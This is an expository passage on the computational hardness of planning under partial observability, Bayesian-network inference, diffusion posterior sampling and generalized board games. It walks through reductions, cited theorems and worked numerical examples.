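| Time step or whole history | Infinite, average reward | No, and neither can a slow one |

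When a policy can depend on the whole history and the horizon is finite, the result is about approximating the value of the best policy, because the policy itself may be too large to write down.

The proof for an agent without observations repeats a test until a small chance of failing each time becomes a large chance of failing at least once. Lusena and colleagues take the hidden-clause test from the PSPACE proof, for a formula with m clauses, and let the agent set every variable. They run the test m^2 times and pay a reward of 1 only if the agent passes every time. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can repeat a satisfying assignment and always collect the reward. If not, every assignment leaves some clause false, so the agent fails each test with probability at least 1/m and passes them all with probability at most (1 - 1/m)^(m^2), which is below e^-m. With 20 clauses, the chance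 of passing all 400 tests is at most about one in a billion. An algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the optimal reward would therefore reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

For policies that use the whole history, the opponent in the formula game plays at random, and a theorem of Adi Shamir's gives formulas for which the agent's chance of winning is close to either 1 or 0. The agent sets the variables once and then has to repeat its settings while the process checks the clauses. To keep the state small, the process stores only one variable's value, hidden from the agent, and all further rewards end if the agent contradicts that value during the check. The game is then repeated k times. With 100 variables and 10,000 repetitions, the best policy earns more than 9,990 if the chance of winning is above 1 - 1/1,024, and at most 210 if the chance is below 1/1,024, even if the agent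 changes its settings during the check.

Even finding a policy that does at least as well as the average can be hard. For policies that may use only the latest observation, Lusena and colleagues construct problems in which a policy earns the full reward if it corresponds to a satisfying assignment of a Boolean formula, and nothing otherwise. If the formula is satisfiable, the average reward is above zero, so only policies that earn the full reward can match it. An efficient algorithm for finding such a policy would therefore prove P = NP.

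If rewards have no upper limit, guaranteeing a plan within a fixed additive error of optimal is no easier than finding an optimal plan, because multiplying all rewards by a large number makes the allowed error relatively small. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* cites later proofs that guaranteeing a fixed additive error is PSPACE-hard even with rewards between 0 and 1. Lusena and colleagues proved that the same guarantee is EXPTIME-hard, and therefore provably intractable, for compactly described MDPs, even though the agent sees the state. Their proof uses rewards so large that writing one down would take exponentially many digits.

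Large rewards also explain why these theorems are compatible with cutting off the horizon. To extend the chained tests to a discounted objective, Lusena and colleagues increase the final reward enough to cancel the discount. With 20 clauses, 20 variables and β = 0.95, that reward is about 10^187. If rewards were capped at 1, an agent with this discount could ignore a payoff 8,400 steps away.

All these theorems concern guarantees that hold on every instance. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many instances, and conclude that testing algorithms on examples may be the best way to judge them.

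### Informative sensors

Some general conditions on an agent's sensors make near-optimal planning take much less computation. In the observable POMDPs of Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, different beliefs must give noticeably different probabilities of observations. If two beliefs differ by d, summed over all states, those probabilities must differ by at least γ × d in total, for some fixed γ above zero. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies this with γ = 1/2. The condition does not restrict how the world changes, which is useful because an engineer can often add a better sensor to a robot but cannot change the terrain.

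Under this condition, the agent's old beliefs soon have little effect on its current ones. Suppose one agent starts from the correct belief and another from a uniform belief over S states, and both see the same observations. After t steps, their beliefs differ on average by at most S × (1 - γ^4)^t. A planner can therefore use only the recent history and still get close to the optimum. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000, this is about 10^30, compared with 10^301 for 2^n.

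The proved bounds are still far from practical. For ten states and γ = 1/2, the formula requires 108 steps to bring the average difference below 0.01. Even with only two actions and ten observations, there are about 10^140 histories of that length. Golowich and colleagues also derived a nearly matching lower bound on the running time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The condition excludes many ordinary tasks, since it requires at least as many possible observations as states. In the corridor of the previous section, three of the four squares look alike, so γ is zero. Dobson and colleagues replaced the condition in November 2026 with a weaker one that covers the corridor. A POMDP is decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the corridor, the agent recognizes the goal and can guess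 at random among the other three squares, so ρ = 1/3.

With ρ = 1/3, at least one of 12 successive guesses is right with probability above 99 percent. If the agent knew which guess was the last correct one, it could compute its belief from only the actions and observations since then. It does not know this, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. This summary is small enough for dynamic programming in quasi-polynomial time, even when the belief depends on the whole history. Computing the best ρ for a given sensor takes polynomial time, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard.

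Every POMDP with S states is decodable with ρ = 1/S, since the agent can always guess at random. But the exponent of the running time contains 1/ρ, so the theorem helps only if ρ stays well above zero as the number of states grows. A warehouse robot can meet this condition if each camera image narrows its position down to a few places, however large the warehouse is, but a robot in a building with a thousand identical rooms does not.

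### Occasional certainty and fixed unknowns

Other conditions concern what an agent learns over a long period. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) call a POMDP weakly revealing if the observations will almost surely identify the exact state again and again, whatever the agent does. One example is a machine that restarts now and then, always in the same condition, and signals each restart.

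Belly and colleagues consider goals that an agent must meet with probability 1 over an infinite run, such as entering forbidden states only finitely many times. No algorithm can decide in general whether an agent can meet such a goal. Revelations stop uncertainty from building up without limit. In the cases they solved, an algorithm needs to track only which states are possible, not how probable each is. The problem then becomes an MDP with at most 2^n - 1 states, one for each non-empty subset of the original n states.

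This makes the problem decidable, but solving it can still take exponential time, and revelations can be very rare. Belly and colleagues give an example with n + 2 states in which the first revelation takes at least 2^n - 1 steps, which is over a billion for 32 states. They suspect that revelations are common in practice but leave the question to later work. On a revealing version of the tiger problem, their exact algorithm did better than three standard deep reinforcement learning methods, but those methods had only 10,000 training steps, so the comparison does not show how well they could do with more.

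In some tasks, the agent is uncertain only because of something it did not know at the start. A mechanic may not know which part of an engine is broken, but once the fault is found, later tests and repairs do not make it uncertain again. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, define a class of such problems, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once an agent knows the state, it therefore always knows it from then on. The class includes the tiger problem and every MDP. The corridor is not in the class, because an agent that moves east from square 1 may reach square 2 or slip and stay on square 1, and the two squares look the same.

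For this class, an algorithm can compute, to any desired precision, the highest probability of ever reaching a goal, with no deadline or discount. In general POMDPs, no algorithm can even tell a probability above 2/3 from one below 1/3. The proved upper bound on the algorithm's running time is triply exponential, so the result removes the undecidability but does not make the problem tractable.

### Planning for the beliefs that occur

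A planner can also save work by considering only beliefs that the agent is likely to hold. In the tiger problem, the belief after listening depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on the left than on the right. After 20 rounds of listening there are 1,048,576 possible histories but only 21 possible beliefs. Dobson and colleagues cite a 2007 result by David Hsu and others that approximate planning is efficient whenever a small set of beliefs comes close to every belief the agent can reach.

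Point-based solvers use this idea without requiring a proof that such a small set exists. They select a finite number of beliefs and, at each stage of dynamic programming, keep only the best policy tree for each one. A solver with 1,000 selected beliefs therefore keeps at most 1,000 trees, however long the horizon. SARSOP, which Hanna Kurniawati, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee published in 2008, concentrates on beliefs that an agent would reach by acting nearly optimally. It maintains a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value, adds beliefs where they help narrow the gap between the bounds, and can stop when the gap is small enough.

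The selection matters because covering all beliefs evenly takes too many points. A grid of every belief whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1 has about 20 million points for 20 states and 4 × 10^13 for 100. Dobson and colleagues note that the practical algorithms lack a proof either that they avoid exponential time or that they get close to the optimum. A solver with upper and lower bounds can still establish how good its plan is for a given problem, but nobody can guarantee in advance how long the bounds will take to converge.

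*Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent that plans while it acts. The planner ignores future observations in parts of its search tree, so those parts don't need separate branches for different observations. It then bounds the resulting loss using only the simplified problem, without solving the original one. For example, a robot crossing an empty hall could plan several moves at once and skip replanning when the bound shows that new sensor readings would make little difference.

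## Bayesian inference

A planner that uses beliefs has to compute them first. Updating a belief takes little computation when a POMDP lists its states, but a world described by 100 true-or-false facts has 2^100 states, and no machine can store a probability for each. A Bayesian network is the usual compact way to represent such a belief. Computing a single probability from such a network is, in general, at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

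A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables. Arrows run to each variable from its parents, the variables on which it directly depends, and the arrows never form a cycle. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

Pr(x1, ..., xn) = Pr(x1 | parents of x1) × ... × Pr(xn | parents of xn)

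In a small example, the season is rainy or dry with equal probability. Rain falls overnight with probability 0.6 in the rainy season and 0.1 in the dry season. A sprinkler runs with probability 0.1 in the rainy season and 0.5 in the dry season. The grass is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained or the sprinkler ran, and is dry otherwise. The conditional probability tables for these four variables contain nine independent numbers, while a single table of all 16 combinations would need 15. For 100 two-valued variables with at most three parents each, a Bayesian network needs at most 800 numbers instead of 2^100 - 1.

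Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others, called the evidence. To find the probability that it rained, given wet grass, one adds the probabilities of all combinations with rain and wet grass (0.315) and divides by the total for all combinations with wet grass (0.5355). The result is 0.59, up from 0.35 before anyone looked at the grass. With 100 two-valued variables, ten of them observed, the same method adds the probabilities of 2^90 combinations.

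### Cooper's reduction

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that inference is NP-hard. As Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains, the reason is that a network can encode a satisfiability problem. For the formula "(x or y) and (not-x or z)", the network has six nodes:

- x, y and z have no parents, and each is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.
- C1 has parents x and y, and is true exactly when "x or y" is.
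- C2 has parents x and z, and is true exactly when "not-x or z" is.
- F has parents C1 and C2, and is true exactly when both are.

Each of the eight assignments to x, y and z has probability 1/8. If x is true, F is true exactly when z is, and if x is false, F is true exactly when y is. Four of the eight assignments therefore satisfy F, so its probability is 0.5. For any formula with n variables, multiplying its probability by 2^n gives the number of satisfying assignments, so exact inference is #P-hard.

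For a longer formula with 400 clauses, F's table would have 2^400 rows if every clause were a parent of F. A chain of nodes keeps the tables short. The first node is true when C1 and C2 are both true, the next is true when the first node and C3 are both true, and so on to the last clause. A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses then becomes a network of 899 nodes, none with more than three parents.

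Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Setting every variable to true satisfies any formula without negations, such as "(a or b) and (b or c)", but finding that five of this formula's eight assignments satisfy it requires going through cases. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proves that counting stays intractable for formulas without negations, even with very short clauses and variables that each occur only a few times.

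### Finding the best explanation

A mechanic may want to know the most probable fault rather than the probability of one particular fault. Park and Darwiche (2004) studied this task in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*. Some variables describe the health of a system's components, some are evidence, and the rest are of no interest in themselves. The goal is to find the most probable combination of values for the health variables given the evidence.

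Two shortcuts can give wrong answers. One is to take the most probable state of each component separately. If exactly one of three components has failed, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each component is probably working, but it is impossible that all three are. The other shortcut is to find the most probable combination of all unobserved variables and keep only the values of the health variables. Suppose a pump is faulty with probability 0.4, in which case a valve is always in the same position, and sound with probability 0.6, in which case the valve is equally likely to be in any of three positions. Each combination with a sound pump then has probability 0.2, so the most probable combination includes a faulty pump even though the pump is probably sound.

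Finding the most probable combination of values for all unobserved variables is NP-complete when posed as a threshold question. It is in NP because checking a proposed combination takes one multiplication per variable. Finding the most probable values for only some of these variables is complete for NP^PP, the class that also contains the search for a good short plan in a compact MDP. This problem is harder because checking a candidate requires summing probabilities over all possible values of the other unobserved variables.

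Park and Darwiche proved this with a network like Cooper's. In the example above, suppose y is the only variable of interest. If y is true, three of the four settings of x and z satisfy the formula, so the probability that y and F are both true is 3/8. If y is false, only one setting does, and the probability that y is false and F is true is 1/8. In general, when there are k variables of interest, most settings of the remaining variables satisfy the formula exactly when the joint probability of the chosen values and F being true exceeds 1/2^(k+1). In this example, the threshold is 1/4. Deciding whether any choice of values makes most of the remaining settings satisfy the formula is a standard NP^PP-complete problem.

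Kwisthout argues in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* that finding a nearly best explanation is also intractable in general, under each of four definitions of "nearly best". These include having a probability close to that of the best explanation, agreeing with it on most variables, and ranking among the top few explanations.

### Estimating probabilities by sampling

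When no variables have been observed, forward sampling can estimate the probability of an event in a Bayesian network. It draws a value for each variable given the values already drawn for its parents, repeats this many times and counts how often the event occurs. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A Randomized Approximation Analysis of Logic Sampling*, analysed how quickly the estimates converge. By a standard inequality, ln(2/δ) / (2ε^2) samples are enough for the error to be at most ε with probability at least 1 - δ. An error of at most 0.01 with 99 percent confidence therefore takes about 26,500 samples, regardless of the number of variables in the network.

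This guarantee concerns absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the true probability. An absolute error of 0.01 is useless for a one-in-a-million risk of an explosion, since an estimate of zero would meet the guarantee. Estimating that risk to within 10 percent of its true value, a relative error, takes about 660 million samples. In general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bound on relative error unless P = NP. Kwisthout points out in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that such an algorithm would have to return zero if and only if the true probability is zero, and so would reveal whether a formula is satisfiable.

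That argument depends on probabilities of exactly zero, which a formula without negations cannot produce. Roth showed that even for most of his restricted formulas, approximating the number of solutions is intractable. The standard argument magnifies a small difference by copying variables. Suppose a host has 20 possible guests, some of whom refuse to meet, and wants to find the largest compatible group, which is an NP-hard problem. A formula with one clause for each quarrelling pair, "a stays away or b stays away", has one solution for each compatible guest list. If each guest is replaced by 40 copies with the same quarrels, each additional member of the largest compatible group multiplies the number of lists by about 2^40, or 10^12. There are at most 2^20, or about 10^6, ways to choose which original guests are represented, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 is still enough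 to determine the size of the largest group. With enough copies, the same argument shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate even within a factor of 2^(n^0.99) for large formulas with n variables.

Huggins says Roth showed that relative approximation is #P-complete, which would make it as hard as exact counting. This is probably too strong. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) argue in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that estimating a count within a factor, with high probability, is provably easier than exact counting for a machine that can get instant answers to NP questions. They say the same holds for only one other relaxation they studied, a new one that requires only telling high probabilities from low ones, with a gap between the two.

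### Rare evidence

Evidence makes sampling much harder. The simplest method, rejection sampling, runs forward sampling and discards every sample that is inconsistent with the evidence. If the evidence has probability 10^-9, a billion samples yield about one that is usable, and collecting 26,500 usable samples requires drawing about 2.65 × 10^13. Evidence this improbable is common, since thirty independent yes-or-no readings, each with probability 1/2, have a joint probability of about 10^-9, and a camera image contains far more than thirty readings.

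Likelihood weighting, a better method, keeps the evidence variables at their observed values, samples the others, and weights each sample by the probability of the evidence given the sampled values. It also fails on Cooper's network when the evidence is that F is true, because only samples that satisfy the formula get a weight above zero. According to *Measuring the Hardness of Stochastic Sampling on Bayesian Networks with Deterministic Causalities* (2012), no efficient procedure can reliably screen out most of the samples that contradict the evidence unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

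Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that other approximation methods face the same difficulty as sampling. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute a conditional probability to within an absolute error of ε on every network, for any ε below 1/2. The same is true of randomized algorithms unless they can solve every problem in NP efficiently. Kwisthout notes that the proof needs only one evidence variable and at most three parents per variable. Always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, so under these assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than that constant answer.

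An algorithm with a smaller guaranteed error could find a satisfying assignment one variable at a time. Suppose its error is at most 0.49, the formula is again "(x or y) and (not-x or z)", and the evidence is that F is true. The true probability of y is 3/4, because y is true in three of the four satisfying assignments. The algorithm might return 0.3. This is below 1/2, so we set y to false by changing its table. In the only remaining satisfying assignment, x and z are true. The true probability of x is now 1, so the algorithm must return at least 0.51, and we set x to true. The same happens with z. The poor estimate for y did no harm because either value of y could still lead to a solution. When only one value can, the error bound keeps the estimate on the correct side of 1/2. If the formula has no solution, checking the final assignment reveals this.

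### Networks without near-certainties

The tables in these proofs contain zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby (1997) proved in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* that efficient approximation is possible when a network has no conditional probabilities close to zero. For each value of a variable, they divide its highest conditional probability by its lowest. The largest such ratio in the network is the local variance bound, B. A burglar alarm that sounds with probability 0.9 during a burglary and 0.1 otherwise has B = 9. If the alarm never sounds without a burglary, B is infinite.

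Their algorithm, a variant of likelihood weighting, guarantees a small relative error with high probability. Kwisthout points out that the number of evidence variables must also be small, though only the tables of the query and evidence variables need to satisfy the bound. With k evidence variables, the largest weight can be B^k times the smallest, so a few samples with large weights can dominate the estimate. For B = 9, that factor is 81 with two evidence variables and about 10^19 with twenty.

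Many weak pieces of evidence can together have the same effect as one conclusive piece. Suppose each clause of a satisfiable 3-SAT formula with 100 variables has 40 unreliable sensors, each reading "true" with probability 0.9 if the clause is true and 0.1 if it is false. If every sensor reads "true", an assignment that violates a clause is at least 9^40 times less probable than one that satisfies them all. There are about 10^30 assignments, and 9^40 is about 10^38, so the satisfying assignments together have all but about 10^-8 of the posterior probability. An agent that could compute this posterior even roughly could solve the formula, even though no table in the network contains a probability below 0.1.

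The 1997 result fits Huggins's summary that determinism is "the enemy" of inference. A robot that estimates its position from two noisy sensors may satisfy the result's conditions, but a technician who reasons about a digital circuit does not, because the inputs to each gate fully determine its output. The exception also does not extend to finding the best explanation, which Park and Darwiche proved remains NP^PP-complete even without evidence and with every probability table entry arbitrarily close to 1/2.

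### Treewidth

Exact inference takes far less time when the network's graph resembles a tree, even if some of its probabilities are zero. Adding up all combinations repeats much of the same work, and the junction-tree algorithm, which most software for Bayesian networks uses in some form, avoids the repetition:

1. Connect every two variables that are parents of the same child, and ignore the directions of the arrows.
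2. Add connections until every cycle of four or more variables has a shortcut.
3. Collect the largest groups of variables that are all connected to one another. Arrange these groups in a tree so that the groups containing any given variable form one connected part of it.
4. Pass tables along the tree. Each group sums over the variables its neighbour lacks, and sends the resulting table to that neighbour.

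In the lawn example, step 1 connects rain and sprinkler, and step 2 adds nothing. The groups are {season, rain, sprinkler} and {rain, sprinkler, grass}. Summing over the seasons in the first group gives four probabilities to pass to the second: 0.055 for rain with the sprinkler on, 0.295 for rain alone, 0.245 for the sprinkler alone and 0.405 for neither. These are enough to answer any question about the grass without considering the season again. In a larger network, one pass in each direction gives the probability of every variable.

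The treewidth w is one less than the size of the largest group when step 2 adds connections to keep that group as small as possible. For n two-valued variables, the tables have at most about n × 2^(w+1) entries, so the computation grows linearly with the size of the network but exponentially with the treewidth. A thousand variables with treewidth 10 need at most about two million entries. A 100 by 100 grid in which each variable depends on the one above it and the one to its left has a treewidth of at least 100, so a single table needs at least 2^101 entries, or about 2.5 × 10^30.

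Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag mention in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that engineers often keep treewidth low by limiting each variable's number of parents. This does not always work, because a grid can have high treewidth even though none of its variables has more than two parents.

Some questions remain hard even in networks with low treewidth. A polytree is a network that has no cycles even when the directions of its arrows are ignored. The table below compares general networks with polytrees in which each variable has few parents.

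| Question | Any network | Polytree with few parents per variable |
|---|---|---|
| Is the probability of the evidence above a threshold? | PP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Is some combination of all unobserved variables probable enough? | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Is some combination of selected variables probable enough? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |

The last question stays hard because an algorithm must sum over the variables of no interest before it maximizes over the others, so it cannot always process the variables in the order that keeps the tables small.

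Kwisthout and colleagues argued in 2010 that low treewidth is necessary as well as sufficient for efficient inference. They proved that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds, no algorithm can solve every instance in time f(G) × s^(g(w)). Here s is the size of the network, w is the treewidth, f is any computable function of the graph G, and g(w) grows more slowly than w / log w. The result holds even for deciding whether a probability is above zero.

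The proof translates constraint satisfaction into inference. In a constraint satisfaction problem, such as map colouring, the task is to find values for variables that obey a list of rules about pairs of variables. Dániel Marx showed in 2007 that such problems need this much time if ETH holds. The translation gives each rule a node that is true when the rule is obeyed, and must then combine these nodes into one, as Cooper's network does. Kwisthout and colleagues combine them with "and" nodes arranged along a tree of groups like the one in the junction-tree algorithm, which adds at most three to the treewidth. A single final node with all the rule nodes as parents would increase the treewidth greatly, and a balanced tree of "and" nodes could do the same.

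The theorem concerns algorithms that accept every network, so particular networks with high treewidth can still allow fast answers. For example, if no variables have been observed, the probabilities of a variable without parents can be read from its table, however complex the rest of the network is. The theorem also assumes ETH, which has turned out to be false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it by counting solutions in subexponential time, as does OpenAI's algorithm.

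### Sampling with generative models

Neural networks can represent probability distributions that nobody could write down as tables. A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from data such as images. To generate an image, a program starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates the score, the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its probability fastest. If these estimates are accurate at every noise level, the program provably generates samples close to the intended distribution in polynomial time.

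Filling in a missing part of a photograph, sharpening a blurred one and reconstructing a medical scan from incomplete measurements all require sampling images from the posterior, the distribution of images given the measurements. Correcting the score for a measurement is easy when no noise is left, but at earlier steps it requires averaging over all the clean images that could have produced the current noisy one. The survey *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025) describes this average as generally intractable and as the main computational bottleneck, and reviews ways to approximate it.

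*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can sample efficiently from every such posterior if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert it except on a negligible fraction of its outputs. Much of cryptography depends on such functions. Their existence would imply P ≠ NP, so the proof relies on a stronger assumption than the NP-hardness results do.

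A pair made up of a random string s and its image f(s) is easy to generate by choosing s first and then computing f(s). But given only f(s), a sample from the posterior has to include a string that f maps to that value, so a fast posterior sampler would invert f.

Gupta and colleagues also had to make sure that a neural network of moderate size could compute the scores, since otherwise a diffusion model could not represent the distribution. With the simple pairs, many strings may contribute to the score at medium noise levels. They therefore encoded each bit of f(s) as a random number on a fine grid, and shifted the grid by half a step for one of the two bit values. Heavy noise blurs the grid into a bell curve, which has a simple score. Under light noise, the network can round to the nearest grid point.

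For the resulting distribution, generating samples is fast, but sampling from the posterior takes more than polynomial time, even if the sampler is allowed to fail on a tenth of all measurements. The theorem therefore applies to typical measurements, not only the worst ones. However, the distribution is artificial, and the theorem does not show whether photographs or medical scans have a similar structure. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods have given promising results in practice, though all of them fail on some inputs.

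The obvious exact method is to generate images until one matches every measurement. If each of 20 independent measurements matches by chance one time in ten, this takes about 10^20 images. Gupta and colleagues showed that no general method can do much better if inverting some one-way function takes exponential time. Methods that denoise many candidate images at once converge to the correct posterior as the number of candidates grows, but a polynomial number is not enough for the hard distributions.

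### Networks that answer queries directly

Another approach is to train a neural network to output the posterior probability directly. A programmer draws many complete samples from a model, hides some of the variables in each, and trains the network to predict the hidden values from the rest. Training may take months, but each later query takes only one pass through the network.

The worst-case limit remains however long a neural network is trained. Consider a Bayesian network with 20 coin variables and a switch for each of the 9,120 possible clauses with three different variables. Setting the switches selects a formula, so every 3-SAT problem on 20 variables is a query to this one model. With n variables, the number of switches grows only as n^3. If a neural network of polynomial size could answer all these queries with an error of at most 0.49, a circuit of polynomial size could solve 3-SAT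 for each n. Most complexity theorists consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP.

Training can, however, produce good average accuracy on queries like those in the training data. The usual training score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the true answer. The true posterior has the best possible average score, so a network whose average is close to that is close to the posterior on most queries. But a programmer who cannot compute the posterior usually does not know the best possible average either, so they cannot tell how far the network is from it.

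A network can be calibrated and still give the wrong probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 35 percent of the occasions when it gives rain a probability of 0.35. In the lawn example, a network that did not take the grass into account and always output 0.35 would be perfectly calibrated, although the correct probability of rain when the grass is wet is 0.59.

A network with high average accuracy can still be wrong about rare evidence. Evidence with probability 10^-9 occurs about once in a billion training samples, and even a completely wrong answer to it changes the average error in the reported probability by at most 10^-9. Plentiful training data does not ensure success on common evidence either. For a one-way function f, a programmer can generate as many pairs of s and f(s) as desired, but no network can learn from them in polynomial time to recover a suitable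 s from a typical f(s), because f would then not be one-way.

One safeguard is to use the network's answers only as proposals. A program samples explanations from the network, computes the exact joint probability of each one with the evidence, and divides it by the network's probability of proposing that explanation. Weighting the samples by these ratios gives correct estimates in the limit of many samples, provided that the network gives every possible explanation a nonzero probability. Very unequal weights suggest that the proposals are poor, but poor proposals can also produce nearly equal weights. If the network gives a one-in-a-billion chance to an explanation whose true posterior probability is 1/2, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, and the weights of the sampled explanations may still be nearly equal.

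## Games against an opponent

In chess, checkers and Go, both players see the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so an agent does not have to infer the state of the game. Perfect play is still hard, because the agent's best move depends on the opponent's best reply, which depends on the agent's best answer to that, and so on to the end of the game.

Minimax search evaluates a position by assuming that both sides play as well as possible. Let V(p) be the result for White from position p, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. If the game is not over, then:

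V(p) = max over moves m of V(p after m), if White is to move

V(p) = min over moves m of V(p after m), if Black is to move

The value of a position in a game against an opponent can be computed with a version of the Bellman equation that uses the opponent's most damaging reply in place of an average over chance outcomes. If each player has b moves available at every turn and the game lasts d turns, there are b^d lines of play. A chess player has about 35 moves available at each turn, and a game with 40 moves by each side lasts 80 turns, which gives 35^80, or roughly 10^123, lines.

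Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as exhaustive search with less work. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is now examining a second move. If the first Black reply to it wins for Black, the second move is worse than the first whatever the other replies are, so the search can skip them. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) states that pruning at best reduces b^d positions to about b^(d/2). The exponent halves because a proof that White can at least draw needs only one good move at each of White's turns, though it must cover every Black reply. A proof that White can do no better is about as long, with the roles reversed.

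In chess, perfect pruning leaves about 10^62 lines of play. A machine that examined 10^18 lines a second would need about 3 × 10^36 years to search them all. Perfect pruning requires the search to try the best move first at every turn, and a program can only estimate which move that is.

Practical programs stop searching after some number of turns and estimate who is ahead, as Claude Shannon proposed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* in 1950. By examining a billion positions, plain minimax can look about six turns ahead in chess, and minimax with perfect pruning can look nearly twelve.

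A game can have a huge number of possible lines of play and still be easy to play perfectly. Aviezri Fraenkel illustrates this with Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. Fifty heaps of up to 1,000 tokens allow about 10^150 positions, far more than chess has. But a player can find a winning move by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and removing tokens so that every column has an even number of 1s. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1. Showing that chess has no comparable shortcut requires a theorem, and the known theorems are about chess generalized to boards of any size.

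### Boards of any size

Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete. Each side still has one king, but the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow with the board. The problem is to decide, for any given arrangement of pieces, whether the player to move can force a win. J. M. Robson proved the same result for Go under Japanese rules in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. All three problems are therefore intractable, and the proofs don't rely on any unproved assumption.

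Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, shows how a game position can encode a long computation. Picture a computer's memory as a row of cells, each of whose contents depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier. Writing the rows for successive steps one below another gives a grid. Two players argue about whether a program halts within 2^n steps on an input of length n:

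1. The first player claims that it does, which means that a certain cell in the last row contains a "halted" symbol.
2. The first player states what the three cells that determine it contained one step earlier. These contents must produce the claimed symbol under the machine's rules.
3. The second player picks one of the three cells, and the first player must justify its contents in the same way.
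4. When they reach the top row, they compare the last claim with the program's input, which both can see.

If the program halts in time, the first player can win by always telling the truth. If it does not, the opening claim is false. Under the machine's rules, three true claims cannot lead to a false one, so whenever the first player supports a false claim with three others, at least one of them is also false. The second player can pick a false one each time, moving up the grid until the claim contradicts the input. The first player can therefore force a win exactly when the program halts within 2^n steps, which takes exponential time to determine. The position is small, containing only the input, the current claims and two counters. For n = 100 it takes a few hundred symbols, though the game can last 2^100 rounds.

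Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra had proved in 1979 that several less artificial games are EXPTIME-complete. In one, called Peek, a box holds a stack of plates with holes in them. Players take turns sliding one of their own plates in or out, and the first to line up a hole through every plate wins. Each plate works like a true-or-false variable. Players set each variable only once in the formula game used for POMDPs, but in Peek they can change the settings repeatedly, so a game may last exponentially many moves.

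Researchers prove a board game hard by building a position whose pieces store the settings of true-or-false variables. In Go, a ko is a place where the players could capture single stones back and forth forever, so it can store one changeable bit. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, note that in Robson's construction all changes during play occur in kos.

These theorems are about determining who wins, and a player might choose the right moves without knowing that. For games without draws, Levin adds an opening stage in which one player proposes a position and the other chooses a side. A perfect player of this version has to know who wins from every position, so no efficient program can play it perfectly. In the original games, a fast program that always chose the right move could play against itself to the end using only polynomial memory, and the result would show who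 wins. If such a program existed, PSPACE would equal EXPTIME, which few theorists expect but nobody has ruled out.

### Rules against endless play

The complexity of a game also depends on how its rules prevent endless play.

| Game on an n-by-n board | Complexity | Intractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess or checkers, no limit on moves | EXPTIME-complete | Yes, proved |
| Chess or checkers, draw after polynomially many moves without progress | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
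| Chess or checkers, no position may recur | EXPSPACE-complete | Yes, proved |
| Go, Japanese rules | EXPTIME-complete | Yes, proved |
| Go, no position may recur | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| Othello or Hex | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |

In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A version of this rule generalized to larger boards keeps the length of games polynomial in the board size, so polynomial memory is enough to solve them. The proof that generalized chess is intractable, which relies on no unproved assumption, therefore applies only to the game without this rule.

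A ban on repeated positions makes every game finite, but it makes chess and checkers harder to analyse, because whether a move is legal then depends on the whole history. Robson proved these versions complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Go under Chinese rules has the same ban, and whether it is also EXPSPACE-complete has been open for more than 40 years. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) proves EXPSPACE-completeness for a variant in which the input also includes a small circuit that recognizes every position that has already occurred.

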